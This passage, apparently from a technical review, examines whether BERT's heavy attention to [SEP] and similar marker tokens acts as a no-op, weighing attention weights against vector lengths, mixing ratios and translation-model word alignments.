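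It is hard to say how large the disturbance is in BERT. If 128 transformed vectors of equal length pointed in unrelated directions, most of their sum would cancel, and their average would be about 9% as long as each vector (one divided by the square root of 128). But Rogers and colleagues describe work showing that BERT's token vectors lie in a narrow cone, so even two random words have rather similar vectors. In that case less may cancel, depending on what the head's matrices do to the part the vectors share. Kovaleva and colleagues did not measure the length of the average.

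So when a score drops, the head may have lost a useful link between words, or the added average may have interfered. If the score stays the same, the rest of the network may just work well despite the average. Neither result isolates the effect of attention to [SEP]. One could test that by setting only the transformed vector of [SEP] to zero, or by removing [SEP] before the softmax step, the two changes that gave 0.40 and 2.0 in the example.

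The gains may also be partly due to chance. The largest are on RTE and MRPC, the two smallest of the seven datasets, with 2,700 and 5,800 examples. Each single-head figure is the best of 144 attempts, so it will look good partly by chance. That can't fully explain the gains on these two tasks, because disabling a random head also raised the score on average. But every comparison uses the same fine-tuned model as its baseline, and the paper reports no repeated runs, so if that baseline scored slightly low by chance, almost any change would look like an improvement.

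The test is better at finding heads whose particular attention weights matter. The STS-B and RTE models rely on the same two heads, one in layer 2 and one in layer 4, which put high weights on words that occur in both sentences, a sensible way to judge whether the sentences agree. By contrast, Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads that link a word like "agitated" to the person it describes, but disabling either one did not reduce accuracy on any task.

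### A BERT trained on Java

The clearest apparent exception to the pattern is in *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, where Sharma, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that [CLS] and [SEP] receive little attention when BERT processes code. The two tokens' average scores lie between 0 and 0.10, compared with 0 to 0.6 for English in Clark and colleagues' study. [SEP] scores higher than [CLS] in every layer, whereas in English [CLS] scores higher in the early layers. Whether these findings contradict the English results depends on the model, how the scores were calculated and the length of the inputs.

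Sharma and colleagues trained a new BERT-base from scratch on about 165,000 samples of Java code with all comments removed. They kept both pre-training tasks and treated lines of code as sentences. The model predicted 87.44% of masked tokens correctly and got 94.75% on next-sentence prediction. The study therefore tests whether the same architecture and training produce the same attention pattern from a different kind of text. Even if they don't, the heads of Google's English BERT may still perform no-ops.

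The two papers count attention to [SEP] differently. Sharma and colleagues divided the total attention to each marker by the number of times it occurs. A standard pair has two [SEP] tokens, so their method gives half the share that Clark and colleagues reported for both together. Halving 0.6 gives 0.3, which is still three times the highest value for Java, so the division alone does not explain the gap. The division does not change the score for [CLS], which occurs once.

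Input length could account for much of the rest, and neither the paper nor *Code Attention BERT*, the code repository published with it, gives one. Clark and colleagues used at most 128 tokens. Suppose that in some head, each of the two [SEP] tokens has a score *c* above that of every other token, and the others are all equal. In a text of *n* tokens, the pair receives

$$\frac{2e^{c}}{2e^{c} + n - 2}$$

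of the weight. If this is 0.5 at 128 tokens, then 2*e*^*c* is 126. With the same scores and 512 tokens, the most that BERT accepts, the share falls to 0.198, or 0.099 for each [SEP]. A head that gives half its weight to [SEP] in Clark and colleagues' setting could thus land at the top of the range for Java without behaving any differently. Scores in a real head would shift with the text, and the Java inputs may well have been shorter than 512 tokens. The calculation only shows that the two sets of numbers aren't comparable without the lengths.

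The comparison with other kinds of token has a similar problem. Sharma and colleagues report that identifiers (the names of variables, methods and classes) receive 30% to 45% of the attention up to layer 11. This must be the combined share of all identifiers, since four identifiers at 30% each would exceed 100%, but the figure for the markers is per token. Sharma and colleagues suggest that identifiers and separators score highly because they are the most frequent tokens in code. If identifiers make up 40% of the tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens would give them 40%.

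One difference from English does hold up in the early layers, where the Java model attends more to [SEP] and English BERT attends more to [CLS]. [SEP] stays ahead in the Java model even after dividing by the number of occurrences, which lowers its figure but not that of [CLS]. Input length can't easily explain this difference either, since both markers appear in the same inputs. In the last layer, the Java model looks much like the English one, with separators such as semicolons and braces receiving the most attention, as full stops and commas do in English.

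Sharma and colleagues also conclude from the low attention to [CLS] that its vector is a poor summary of the code. This doesn't follow, because attention *to* [CLS] determines how much other tokens take from it, while the content of its own vector depends on what [CLS] attends to. They support the conclusion with a test on detecting duplicate code, in which a classifier using the vectors of identifiers reached an F1 score of 0.875 at BERT's final output, about 4% higher than with the [CLS] vector. But they kept BERT's weights frozen, and Devlin and colleagues had warned that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful summary without fine-tuning.

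Testing whether the Java model's markers act as a no-op would require measuring the transformed vectors. *Naturalness of Attention* examines both transformed vectors and attention weights in CodeBERT, another model for programming languages, but it studies how the model captures the syntax of Java and Python.

### Measurements of encoders since 2025

Recent work mostly studies models that generate text, so there are few new figures for BERT and other encoder models. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) still relies on early studies for its account of [SEP] and [CLS]. I found no measurements of attention to separators in newer encoders such as ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT.

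Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, ran the pre-trained BERT-base on 128-token texts. [CLS] received the most attention in layer 1, and full stops and commas received the most in the last layers, which agrees with the 2019 results. They do not report a share of attention for either marker. They use "sentence separators" to mean punctuation marks, so their findings on separators don't cover [SEP].

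*CTR-Sink* (2025) inserted extra [CLS] tokens into inputs for a language model that predicts which items a user will click on. Each inserted token received more attention than the other tokens, so the effect isn't tied to the start of the text. The paper shows this only in a plot and doesn't report the share of attention these tokens received.

*What are you sinking?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025) gives the most detailed numbers. It compares BERT-base and XLM-RoBERTa-large, a larger multilingual encoder, with a range of text-generating models. In both encoders, some heads in the early layers specialize entirely in the opening marker, and some in later layers specialize entirely in the closing one. In BERT, the highest attention value listed is 0.34 in the first layer, 0.88 in the middle of the network and 0.81 at the end. These are maxima, so they can't be compared with Clark and colleagues'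 average of more than half. The inputs were also single sentences of 6 to 50 tokens, and by the formula above, the same scores give a marker a larger share of attention in a shorter text.

Ruscio and colleagues argue that the markers serve as fixed reference points that help the model keep its token vectors in a consistent arrangement, so they do not consider this attention a no-op. One of their measurements seems to support this. In BERT, the cosine similarity between a reference token's value vector and the change in the attending tokens' vectors averaged 0.81, so the tokens' vectors move largely in the direction of the marker's value vector.

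But cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, and the no-op reading is a claim about length. If a head puts 99% of its weight on [SEP], its output will point in nearly the same direction as the [SEP] vector, even if that vector is so short that the output barely changes the token. In the three-token example, [SEP] supplies 0.099 of the head's 0.119 output at a weight of 0.99, but only a quarter of the output at a weight of 0.8.

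## The length of the vectors that attention adds up

The no-op reading depends on the length of the marker's transformed vector, which the cosine similarities of Ruscio and colleagues don't measure. Kobayashi and colleagues had already measured this length throughout BERT-base in 2020. They called their method norm-based analysis, after the mathematical term for a vector's length, and contrasted it with the weight-based analysis of the 2019 studies. They also applied their method to a translation model in the same paper.

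### Weight times length

If one term of the sum $y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ vanished and the others stayed as they are, the head's output would move by exactly that term. The length of the term is therefore a natural measure of what token *j* adds:

$$\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\| = \alpha_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|$$

The double bars stand for a vector's length, the square root of the sum of the squares of its 768 numbers. The equation holds because attention weights are never negative, so multiplying a vector by a weight scales its length without changing its direction.

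In the three-token example each vector is a single number, and its length is its absolute value.

| Token | Share of the attention weight | Weighted length | Share of the total weighted length |
|---|---|---|---|
| noun | 10% | 0.30 | 62.5% |
| verb | 10% | 0.10 | 20.8% |
| [SEP] | 80% | 0.08 | 16.7% |

[SEP] comes first by weight and last by weighted length.

Weighted length also differs from Clark and colleagues' gradient, $g_i \cdot f(x_j)$, where $g_i$ is the loss gradient at the head's output. Multiplying that gradient by the attention weight gives a rough estimate of how much the token's term affects the loss:

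$$\alpha_{ij}\; g_i \cdot f(x_j) = \alpha_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|\,\|g_i\|\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues measure $\alpha_{ij}\|f(x_j)\|$ and ignore the angle. Their measure needs no loss and no task, but a long vector that points in a useless direction counts as much as one that changes the prediction.

Weighted length does not capture the sum-to-one effect either, so it does not reflect the fall in the example's output from 2.0 to 0.48.

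### The curves for BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues ran uncased BERT-base on the Wikipedia data that Clark and colleagues released, which has 992 sequences of up to 128 tokens, with an average of 122. They sorted the tokens into [CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas, and everything else. For each group, they added up the attention weights in every head, then averaged over the attending tokens and over the 12 heads of each layer. They did the same with the weighted lengths.

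The weight curves reproduce the 2019 pattern, with very large shares for [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation. In the length curves, these tokens generally contribute little. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that BERT pays "poor attention to special tokens", contrary to previous studies. The two sets of results are compatible, since the weights are as high as Clark and colleagues said, but Kobayashi and colleagues measure attention by vector length instead of weight.

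The length curves probably make [SEP] look less important, relative to the other tokens, than it is in the head's actual output. Kobayashi and colleagues take the length of each weighted vector and then add up the lengths within a group. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when a head adds them, but their lengths do not. Cancellation could shrink the sum for the other tokens the most, because they make up nearly 90% of all tokens, while the two [SEP] vectors are likely to be similar and to reinforce each other.

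Suppose that 100 ordinary tokens share half of a head's attention weight equally, and that their transformed vectors have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. Their weighted lengths add up to 0.5, but the sum of the weighted vectors has a length of only about 0.05. Suppose the two [SEP] tokens share the other half and have identical transformed vectors of length 0.2. Because these vectors point the same way, their weighted lengths add up to 0.1 and their sum also has length 0.1. [SEP] therefore accounts for a sixth of the total of the weighted lengths, but its part of the head's output is about twice as long as the part from all the other tokens together.

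Real heads spread their weight less evenly, so their vectors cancel less than in the example. But in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) found that, on 500 movie-review sentences, BERT's transformed vectors were much less alike in direction than its token vectors, and nearly unrelated in the first layers. The [SEP] weights peak in layers 6 to 10, where the cancellation may be weaker.

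Even so, [SEP] doesn't supply much information. In the invented example, the head's whole output has a length of about 0.11, compared with 0.5 for a head that puts half of its weight on one ordinary word. The output is short and comes mostly from [SEP], as expected of a no-op when softmax makes an exact zero impossible.

### How much the lengths vary

Before comparing groups, Kobayashi and colleagues checked whether the transformed vectors differ in length. If they didn't, the weights alone would be an adequate measure. For each head, they computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean. It averages 0.22 across heads, so a typical vector is between 0.78 and 1.22 times as long as the average one.

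The spread is widest in head 4 of layer 2, where vector lengths range from 0.96 to 12.66. It is narrowest in head 7 of the same layer, where they range from 1.35 to 6.15, with a mean of 4.00. Even the shortest vector in head 7 is too long for a good no-op. If the token with that vector received half of the attention weight and tokens with vectors of average length received the other half, it would still make up a quarter of the total weighted length.

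The average coefficient of variation of 0.22 is compatible with the no-op explanation, which needs [SEP] to have a far shorter vector than other tokens. Only 2 of the 122 tokens in an average sequence are [SEP], so the lengths of their vectors have little effect on the coefficient. Even if both had vectors of length zero and all the others were equally long, it would be only 0.13. The variation is a reason to look at the lengths, but evidence for a no-op has to come from comparing them between groups of tokens.

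The differences in length arise mostly inside the heads. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the token vectors *x* as they enter each layer and found an average coefficient of variation of 0.12, about half the figure for the transformed vectors. Layer normalization at the end of the previous layer keeps the lengths of *x* close together. In layer 7, where [SEP] draws heavy attention, the mean length is 21.64 and the smallest is 11.87, so [SEP] enters the layer with at least half the average length. If its transformed vector is much shorter than the rest, the head's matrices must do most of the shortening. The matrices stretch some directions more than others, and in each head that Kobayashi and colleagues sampled, the largest stretch was at least 1.8 times the smallest.

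### Heads that attend heavily to [SEP] give it short vectors

The more specific evidence for the no-op is a rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of the transformed vector. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

| Tokens that receive the attention | Number of pairs | Rank correlation of weight and length |
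|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 34,886,592 | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | 17,443,296 | −0.34 |
| commas and full stops | 182,838,528 | −0.25 |
| other tokens | 1,944,928,224 | −0.06 |

When [SEP] receives a large attention weight, its vector tends to be short, so the product of the two stays small. For ordinary words, weight and length are practically unrelated.

#### Two descriptions of the same correlation

The paper describes the correlated quantity as the length of the transformed vector, $\|f(x)\|$, in the main text and the table, but as the weighted length, $\alpha\|f(x)\|$, in the appendix. The appendix defines the weight as an average over all the attending tokens. A correlation of −0.69 with the weighted length would be a much stronger finding, because it would mean that the more weight [SEP] receives, the less it adds, even after its vector is multiplied by that weight.

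The numbers fit the main text better. The weight is a factor in the weighted length, and weights vary over a far wider range than lengths do. Sorting ordinary tokens by weighted length would therefore give nearly the same order as sorting them by weight. The correlation between the two would be strongly positive for other tokens, but the table gives −0.06.

The counts of pairs don't fit the appendix either. The table lists 17,443,296 pairs for [CLS], which is 144 times the number of tokens in the data (about 121,000), or one pair for every attending token in every head. Averaging over the attending tokens would leave one pair per sequence and head, or 142,848 pairs. The appendix most likely contains a notation error, and the −0.69 refers to unweighted length.

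#### What varies in the correlation

The transformed vector of a token is the same whichever token attends to it. Within one head and one text, a given [SEP] therefore has a single length, while the weights on it differ from word to word. A constant can't correlate with anything, so the −0.69 must come from differences between heads, layers and texts. Since [SEP] starts out with nearly the same vector in every text, most of the variation is probably between the 144 heads. The 35 million pairs are therefore far from independent, and their number adds little to the precision of the result.

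The correlation means that heads that put more weight on [SEP] tend to give it shorter vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues also plotted the average weight and average vector length for [SEP] in all 144 heads, and in most heads one is large and the other is small.

The [SEP] vector is shortest in the heads that give [SEP] the most weight, where a long vector would distort the output most. This pattern is more telling than a short vector in every head, which could occur regardless of weight if [SEP] were merely an uninformative token.

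However, the correlation doesn't show how the two halves of a no-op combine at a particular word. A head such as 8-10 should produce a short output for a preposition, when it attends to [SEP], and a longer one for a direct object, when it attends to the verb. The most direct test would be to compare the length of the head's total output in these two cases, but the paper's BERT experiments pool all attending words.

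#### Support for the no-op

Kobayashi and colleagues point out that a large weight on [SEP] does not by itself establish a no-op. They found that where heads put large weights on [SEP], its transformed vectors are short, so its contribution is small. They conclude that the results support the no-op interpretation, in which attention to [SEP] is a signal to collect nothing.

The length measurements also help to interpret the small gradients, which could come from a short vector or from one whose direction hardly affects the loss. They suggest that a short vector is at least a large part of the explanation, though Clark and colleagues worked mainly with the cased model and Kobayashi and colleagues with the uncased one.

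The evidence for [CLS] is new but weaker. Clark and colleagues had no gradient curve for it, so the small weighted lengths are the first indication that other tokens take little from [CLS]. But its correlation of −0.34 is only half as strong as that for [SEP], so it is more plausible that some heads attend to [CLS] and take something substantial from it. The correlation is weaker still for commas and full stops, perhaps because they are ordinary tokens that sometimes carry grammatical information and sometimes receive surplus attention weight.

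### Common words have short vectors too

Kobayashi and colleagues reproduced BERT's training data and counted how often each of the roughly 30,000 items in BERT's vocabulary occurs. The full stop ranks second, the comma third, [SEP] 28th and [CLS] 50th. The researchers suspected that BERT limits the contribution of frequent, uninformative words in general by giving them short vectors.

To test this, they averaged the attention weight each token receives and the length of its vector over all 144 heads, then compared both averages with the token's frequency rank, where rank 1 is the most common word. The rank correlation is 0.75 for vector length, so rarer words tend to have longer vectors, and 0.06 for attention weight.

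Without special tokens, full stops and commas, the correlation with length is 0.69, so the effect doesn't depend on those tokens. The correlation with weight rises to 0.28, so among ordinary words the rarer ones draw somewhat more attention. The few very common tokens that draw very large weights probably hide this pattern when they are included.

This result makes the short vector of [SEP] less peculiar, since BERT appears to pass on little from common tokens in general. But this trend does not explain why heads attend to [SEP] rather than to "the", which should also have a short vector. A short vector lets a head put surplus weight on a token with little effect on the head's output. Some other property, perhaps the outlier activations that Puccetti and colleagues found, has to make the heads' queries match the key of [SEP].

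The frequency effect also weakens one argument based on the correlations. Training could have shortened the vectors of common tokens because those tokens rarely help predict a masked word, even if no head needed a token it could attend to with little effect on its output. This would explain the general trend but not the difference between heads, since [SEP] is equally frequent for all of them.

### Direction, and the reason the vectors are short

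A short vector can still matter if it points in a direction that later layers are sensitive to, and a vector's length doesn't show its direction. In the three-token example, if [SEP] had a value of −0.1 instead of 0.1, its weighted length would still be 0.08, but the output would fall from 0.48 to 0.32 because [SEP] would cancel part of what the noun and the verb contribute.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, propose a measure that keeps the sign. Instead of taking the length of each weighted vector, they project it onto the head's output $y_i$:

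$$c_{ij} = \frac{y_i \cdot \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)}{\|y_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|f(x_j)\|}{\|y_i\|}\,\cos(y_i, f(x_j))$$

These scores add up to 1 over all the tokens, and a token whose contribution opposes the output gets a negative score. If [SEP] has a value of −0.1, the noun scores 0.94, the verb 0.31 and [SEP] −0.25.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone applied the measure to models that generate text, in which the first token draws heavy attention and has a short transformed vector, as [SEP] does in BERT. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, this vector points slightly away from those of the other tokens, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The other tokens' vectors have a similarity of about 0.2 with one another. Using 128 texts of 1,024 tokens, they gradually shrank the first token's vector to zero in layers 2 to 30. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, rose steadily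 as the vector shrank, which suggests that the vector affects the model's predictions even though it is short.

They suggest that the many tiny weights on ordinary tokens add up to a vector in a direction these tokens share, and that the first token's vector cancels part of it. A head that uses its most-attended token this way still does almost nothing, but it depends on that token's vector for the cancellation. Removing the vector would therefore leave the head with a small effect.

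It is unclear how far this result carries over to BERT. The experiment changes 29 layers at once, so effects that are negligible in a single head could add up. Llama's tokens attend only leftwards, and the token they attend to heavily is the first, whereas BERT's [SEP] is in the middle and at the end. Cunningham and Muça Cirone expect their measure to work for models like BERT but tested it only on models that generate text. They found it better than weighted length at predicting which tokens a model needs, but their main comparison left out the heavily attended tokens, so that result concerns ordinary words.

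In BERT, Clark and colleagues' small gradients suggest that the vector of [SEP] does not point in a direction that strongly affects the prediction of masked words. This evidence applies to one head at a time, so it doesn't show what would happen if one zeroed the vector in all the heads of layers 6 to 10 together.

The correlation between weight and length also cannot show which came first. Training may have moved weight onto a token whose transformed vector was already short, because this let a head add almost nothing to its output. Or the heads may have put weight on [SEP] for an unrelated reason, such as an outlier value that makes its key match almost any query, and training then shortened its transformed vector to limit the harm.

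Both histories end in the same network, in which attention to [SEP] adds little. Which one is correct therefore matters for explaining why BERT attends to [SEP], but hardly for whether that attention does anything. Telling them apart would require measuring attention weights and vector lengths at many points during training, and Kobayashi and colleagues examined only the finished model.

### How much of its own vector a token keeps

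The 2020 measurements stop at the output of a single head, but in 2021 Kobayashi and colleagues extended their analysis to the residual connection and layer normalization.

#### Splitting up layer normalization

The residual connection is easy to include, since it just adds one more vector to the sum. Layer normalization looks harder because it divides by a number that depends on all the tokens. For an input *y* it computes

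$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \frac{y - m(y)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here *m*(*y*) is the mean of the 768 numbers and *s*(*y*) their standard deviation, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. If *y* is a sum of vectors $y_j$, the mean of *y* is the sum of their means. So one can write

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j g_y(y_j) + \beta, \qquad g_y(y_j) = \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma$$

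The decomposition is exact because it divides every part by the same *s*(*y*), computed once from the whole sum. Even so, a part does not necessarily equal the change that deleting a token would cause, because the deletion would also alter *s*(*y*) and the attention weights.

Kobayashi and colleagues then gather the parts into two vectors. One, which they call the context-mixing effect, adds up everything that the heads bring in from other tokens. The other, the preserving effect, contains the token's own vector from the residual connection and whatever the heads take from the token itself. The context-mixing ratio for token *i* is

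$$r_i = \frac{\|\text{mixing}_i\|}{\|\text{mixing}_i\| + \|\text{preserving}_i\|}$$

Unlike the 2020 curves, this ratio uses the length of a sum of vectors, so it already reflects any cancellation between tokens or between heads.

#### The ratio in BERT and RoBERTa

They computed the ratio on the same Wikipedia sequences, this time with about 12% of the tokens replaced by mask markers, as in pre-training. They compared five versions of the ratio to see what each component does. The second model in the comparison, RoBERTa, has the same design as BERT-base but was trained without next-sentence prediction.

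| What the ratio takes into account | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weighted vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with the residual connection assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weighted vectors and the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Weighted vectors, residual connection and layer normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

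In BERT-base, a token gives itself only 2.9% of its attention weight, so nearly everything seems to come from the other tokens. Measured by the lengths of the weighted vectors, its own share rises to about 15%, as one would expect if much of the weight goes to tokens that add little. The largest change comes from including the residual connection at its actual size, which reduces the other tokens' share to 18.8%. The vector they contribute is then on average about 0.23 times as long as the one the token keeps.

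The ratio ranges from 1.3% to 61.3% for individual tokens and layers, but its average varies little with the type of text, staying between 18.3% and 18.6% on movie reviews, news and sentence pairs from various genres. Across 25 BERT-base models trained from different random starting points, it averages 17.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4. It varies more with model size, and is 14.9% in BERT-large and 37.3% in a tiny BERT with two layers.

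#### Why attention adds so little

Kobayashi and colleagues give three reasons for the low ratio. First, in the no-op pattern, heads put large weights on short vectors, which shortens their output. Second, layer normalization has a learned scale γ that gives more weight to the residual part, lowering the ratio from 22.3% to 18.8%. Third, the value and output matrices shrink most inputs. Assuming, roughly, that inputs are random and that all heads in a layer use the same weights, the researchers estimate that the matrices scale a vector by 0.88 on average in BERT-base and by 0.80 in BERT-large. The tiny BERT lengthens vectors by a factor of 1.86, which fits its high ratio.

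RoBERTa-base's matrices lengthen a typical input by a factor of 1.30, yet its ratio of 16.2% is lower than BERT-base's. Shrinking matrices therefore can't be the general explanation, and more of the effect must come from large weights being paired with short vectors or from vectors cancelling each other out. Kobayashi and colleagues did not measure how much each cause contributes.

The three-token example shows how strong the no-op part could be. With a residual of length 10, the head's output of length 0.48 gives a mixing ratio of 4.6%. Without [SEP], the output has length 2.0 and the ratio is 16.7%.

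The low ratio may also explain why Kovaleva and colleagues could disable whole heads, by making their attention weights uniform, with little loss in performance. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that this worked because the residual connection and layer normalization reduce the attention signal anyway. That is plausible, but they measured the 18.8% with BERT's learned weights, and uniform weights could give a higher ratio.

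#### Tokens that take in more

Masked tokens take in more from their surroundings than tokens do on average. In the middle and deep layers, the ratio for masked tokens is 19% to 30%, compared with 15% to 20% overall. They need more context because BERT has to work out the hidden word from it, while unmasked words are already known.

Kobayashi and colleagues use this to explain the low average. Most input tokens are unmasked and suit their context, so BERT mainly has to pass them through unchanged. This partly answers whether BERT's heads face anything like the task in Ran-Milo's theorem, where the right output is zero almost everywhere. When BERT predicts masked words, large updates do seem to be useful at only a minority of positions. The right update at the other positions may not be zero, however, because an unmasked word may still need to take in context to be useful to a masked one.

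[CLS] also takes in more in the later layers of BERT-base, where its ratio is highest in the last or second-to-last layer. Kobayashi and colleagues connect this late peak with next-sentence prediction. The peak also agrees with Clark and colleagues' finding that [CLS] spreads its attention widely in the last layer. In both RoBERTa models, which never trained on next-sentence prediction, the ratio for the opening marker is highest in the first layer. BERT-large has the same early peak although it did train on that task, so the task cannot fully explain where the peak occurs.

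A token's frequency is also related to how much of its own vector it keeps when attention updates it. In BERT-base the rank correlation between frequency rank and mixing ratio is −0.54, so common words replace more of their own vector with context than rare words do. The 2020 result showed that common words also contribute less to other tokens' vectors. The correlation is stronger in BERT-large (−0.71), close to zero in a medium-sized BERT (−0.02) and positive in the smaller ones (up to 0.42). Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that only large enough models learn to discount common words. Even at the size of BERT-base, though, the correlation is noticeably weaker in the 25 retrained models, averaging −0.36.

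#### Is length the right measure?

Ferrando and colleagues object that length ignores direction and that, because computing it squares every number, the few outlier activations dominate it. The second objection affects the mixing ratio. The residual connection carries a token's outlier values along with the rest of its vector, so they may make the preserved part longer than its useful content warrants. In that case 18.8% would understate how much a token takes from its context.

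Their alternative measures how close each part comes to the attention step's final output, and counts nearer parts as contributing more. They compared it with the 2021 lengths on models fine-tuned for classification, including BERT. For each measure, they combined the scores across layers, deleted the input tokens with the highest scores and recorded how far the probability of the predicted label fell. A better measure should produce a larger fall. On movie-review sentences, the average fall for BERT was 0.134 with lengths and 0.300 with distances. Distances also did better on all the other datasets they tried, and in RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT).

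This is good evidence that length is a crude guide to which words drive a prediction, but much weaker evidence against the finding about [SEP]. The test follows information through all 12 layers to the final label and includes the residual connection, while the 2020 result concerns what one head takes from one token. If a head's transformed vector for [SEP] is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing from [SEP], whichever way the vector points. The uncertain cases are vectors that are short but not negligible, and the average curves do not show how many of BERT's heads have them.

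## End-of-sentence and punctuation tokens in translation models

Translation models show much the same pattern as BERT, and they make it easier to see what a word's vector depends on when attention adds almost nothing to it. A translation Transformer has two stacks of layers, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder works much like BERT and turns the source sentence into one vector per token. The decoder generates the translation one token at a time. Each decoder layer attends first to the target prefix (the part of the translation already generated) and then to the encoder's vectors.

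In a translation model, the decoder gets information about the source sentence only through cross-attention, where the query comes from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder. The attention weights cover only source tokens and must sum to 1, so the decoder has to attend to the source even when the source isn't useful for predicting the next token. The residual connection carries the decoder's own vector, which contains information from the target prefix, around the cross-attention layer. The source sentence ends with an end-of-sentence token, a marker much like BERT's final [SEP].

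### Word alignment and its error rate

Researchers have long hoped to use cross-attention weights as word alignments, which match source words to the corresponding words in the translation. The review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) quotes a 2017 warning by Koehn and Knowles that attention may "dramatically diverge" from word alignment.

Och and Ney introduced the standard score, the alignment error rate, in 2000. In *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models* (2003), they define an alignment as a set of links between positions in the two sentences. Human annotators often disagree about idioms and free translations, so they mark some links as sure and others as merely possible. If *S* is the set of sure links, *P* the set of possible links (including the sure ones) and *A* the set a method proposes, the alignment error rate is

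$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Suppose the annotators marked 8 sure links and 2 possible ones, and a method proposes 10 links, of which 7 are sure, 1 is possible and 2 are wrong. The alignment error rate (AER) is 1 − (7 + 8)/(10 + 8), or 16.7%. A lower AER means closer agreement with the annotators, but it doesn't guarantee that the translation model relied on the words they linked.

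Some words have no counterpart in the other sentence. Och and Ney's statistical aligners, which learn correspondences from large collections of translated sentences, link such words to an artificial "empty word", and these links do not count in *A*. One of their models has a separate setting for the probability of moving to the empty word, which they fixed at 0.2. The weight given to the empty word affects alignment quality. *Improving IBM Word-Alignment Model 1* (Moore, 2004) cut the AER of a simple aligner by about 30% with three changes, one of which gave the empty word extra weight. Statistical aligners therefore had a designated place for unmatched words long before anyone noticed neural networks attending to marker tokens.

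### Alignments from weights and from vector lengths

Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether measuring vector lengths, as they had done for BERT, gives better alignments than the attention weights alone. They trained a German-to-English model with six encoder layers, six decoder layers and four heads per layer on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, using five random seeds. They then compared the alignments with human ones for 508 sentence pairs. They fed the decoder the reference translation instead of its own output so that the English words matched those the annotators had linked.

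For each English word, the weight-based method picks the German word with the highest total attention weight across a layer's heads. The length-based method adds up the weighted vectors from those heads and picks the German word whose summed vector is longest. If the end-of-sentence token is picked, Kobayashi and colleagues leave the English word unlinked, so this token serves as the empty word.

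At each step, the decoder takes in the latest English word and predicts the next one, so its attention could be assigned to either word. In Kobayashi and colleagues' example, the decoder takes in "a" and predicts "student". The early layers attend to "ein", which matches the input word, and the later layers to "Schüler", which matches the output word. The researchers therefore scored every layer both ways. The table gives the AER in percent, averaged over the five seeds.

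| How the alignment is read off | Aligned with the output word | Aligned with the input word |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, best layer | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Weighted vector lengths, best layer | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Weighted vector lengths, layer with the longest weighted vectors | 83.0 | 25.0 |

Two widely used statistical aligners, fast_align and GIZA++, score 28.4 and 21.0, so the translation model does better than fast_align but worse than GIZA++ when alignments are read from lengths. With the input word, lengths beat weights by 4.8 points. The standard deviation between seeds is 3.7 for weights and 1.5 for lengths, so five seeds give only a rough estimate of this advantage. The gap was larger in a second set of models with eight heads per layer, which scored 38.7 with weights and 26.3 with lengths.

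Kobayashi and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the weight-based and length-based methods to the same cause as in BERT. In their plots, the end-of-sentence token gets large weights but has short transformed vectors. Suppose that for "student", this token has a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1, while "Schüler" has a weight of 0.3 and a vector of length 1. The weight-based method leaves "student" unlinked because the end-of-sentence token has the larger weight. The length-based method multiplies weight by length, which gives 0.06 for the end-of-sentence token and 0.30 for "Schüler", so it correctly links "student" to "Schüler".

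#### Why the input word works better

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, also recommend aligning each target word using the attention weights from the step where it is the decoder's input, when it can affect them. The weights at each step are computed before the decoder chooses its output word. If two translations diverge at that point and use words that match different source words, the same weights can't be right for both.

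With this change alone, Chen and colleagues reached an AER of 20.9 for German to English using only attention weights, better than Kobayashi and colleagues' result with lengths. Each group trained its own models, so the gap may not come from the method. Kobayashi and colleagues also suspect that earlier studies dropped the end-of-sentence token before computing alignments, which would remove much of the problem that using lengths solves.

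#### The result that Kobayashi and colleagues left open

The layer with the longest weighted vectors gives the best alignments with the input word, with an alignment error rate (AER) of 25.0, but very bad alignments with the output word, with an AER of 83.0. Single heads with longer weighted vectors also tend to align better with the input word and worse with the output word. In one of the five models, the rank correlation between a head's average weighted length and its AER is −0.44 with the input word and 0.56 with the output word. Kobayashi and colleagues left the reason to future work.

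The setup of the comparison explains part of this. The length of a layer's weighted vectors does not depend on which English word is assigned to the step, so the same layer has the longest vectors in both columns. That layer is evidently layer 2, which attends to the source word for the input word. Scoring it against the output word compares, for example, "ein" with the annotators' link for "student", so the alignment is wrong nearly every time.

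This does not explain why the early layers, which look up a word already written, add longer vectors than the later layers, which look up the next word. Perhaps the later layers often take little from the source because the target prefix is enough to predict that word.

### Attention to the end of the sentence as a control on source use

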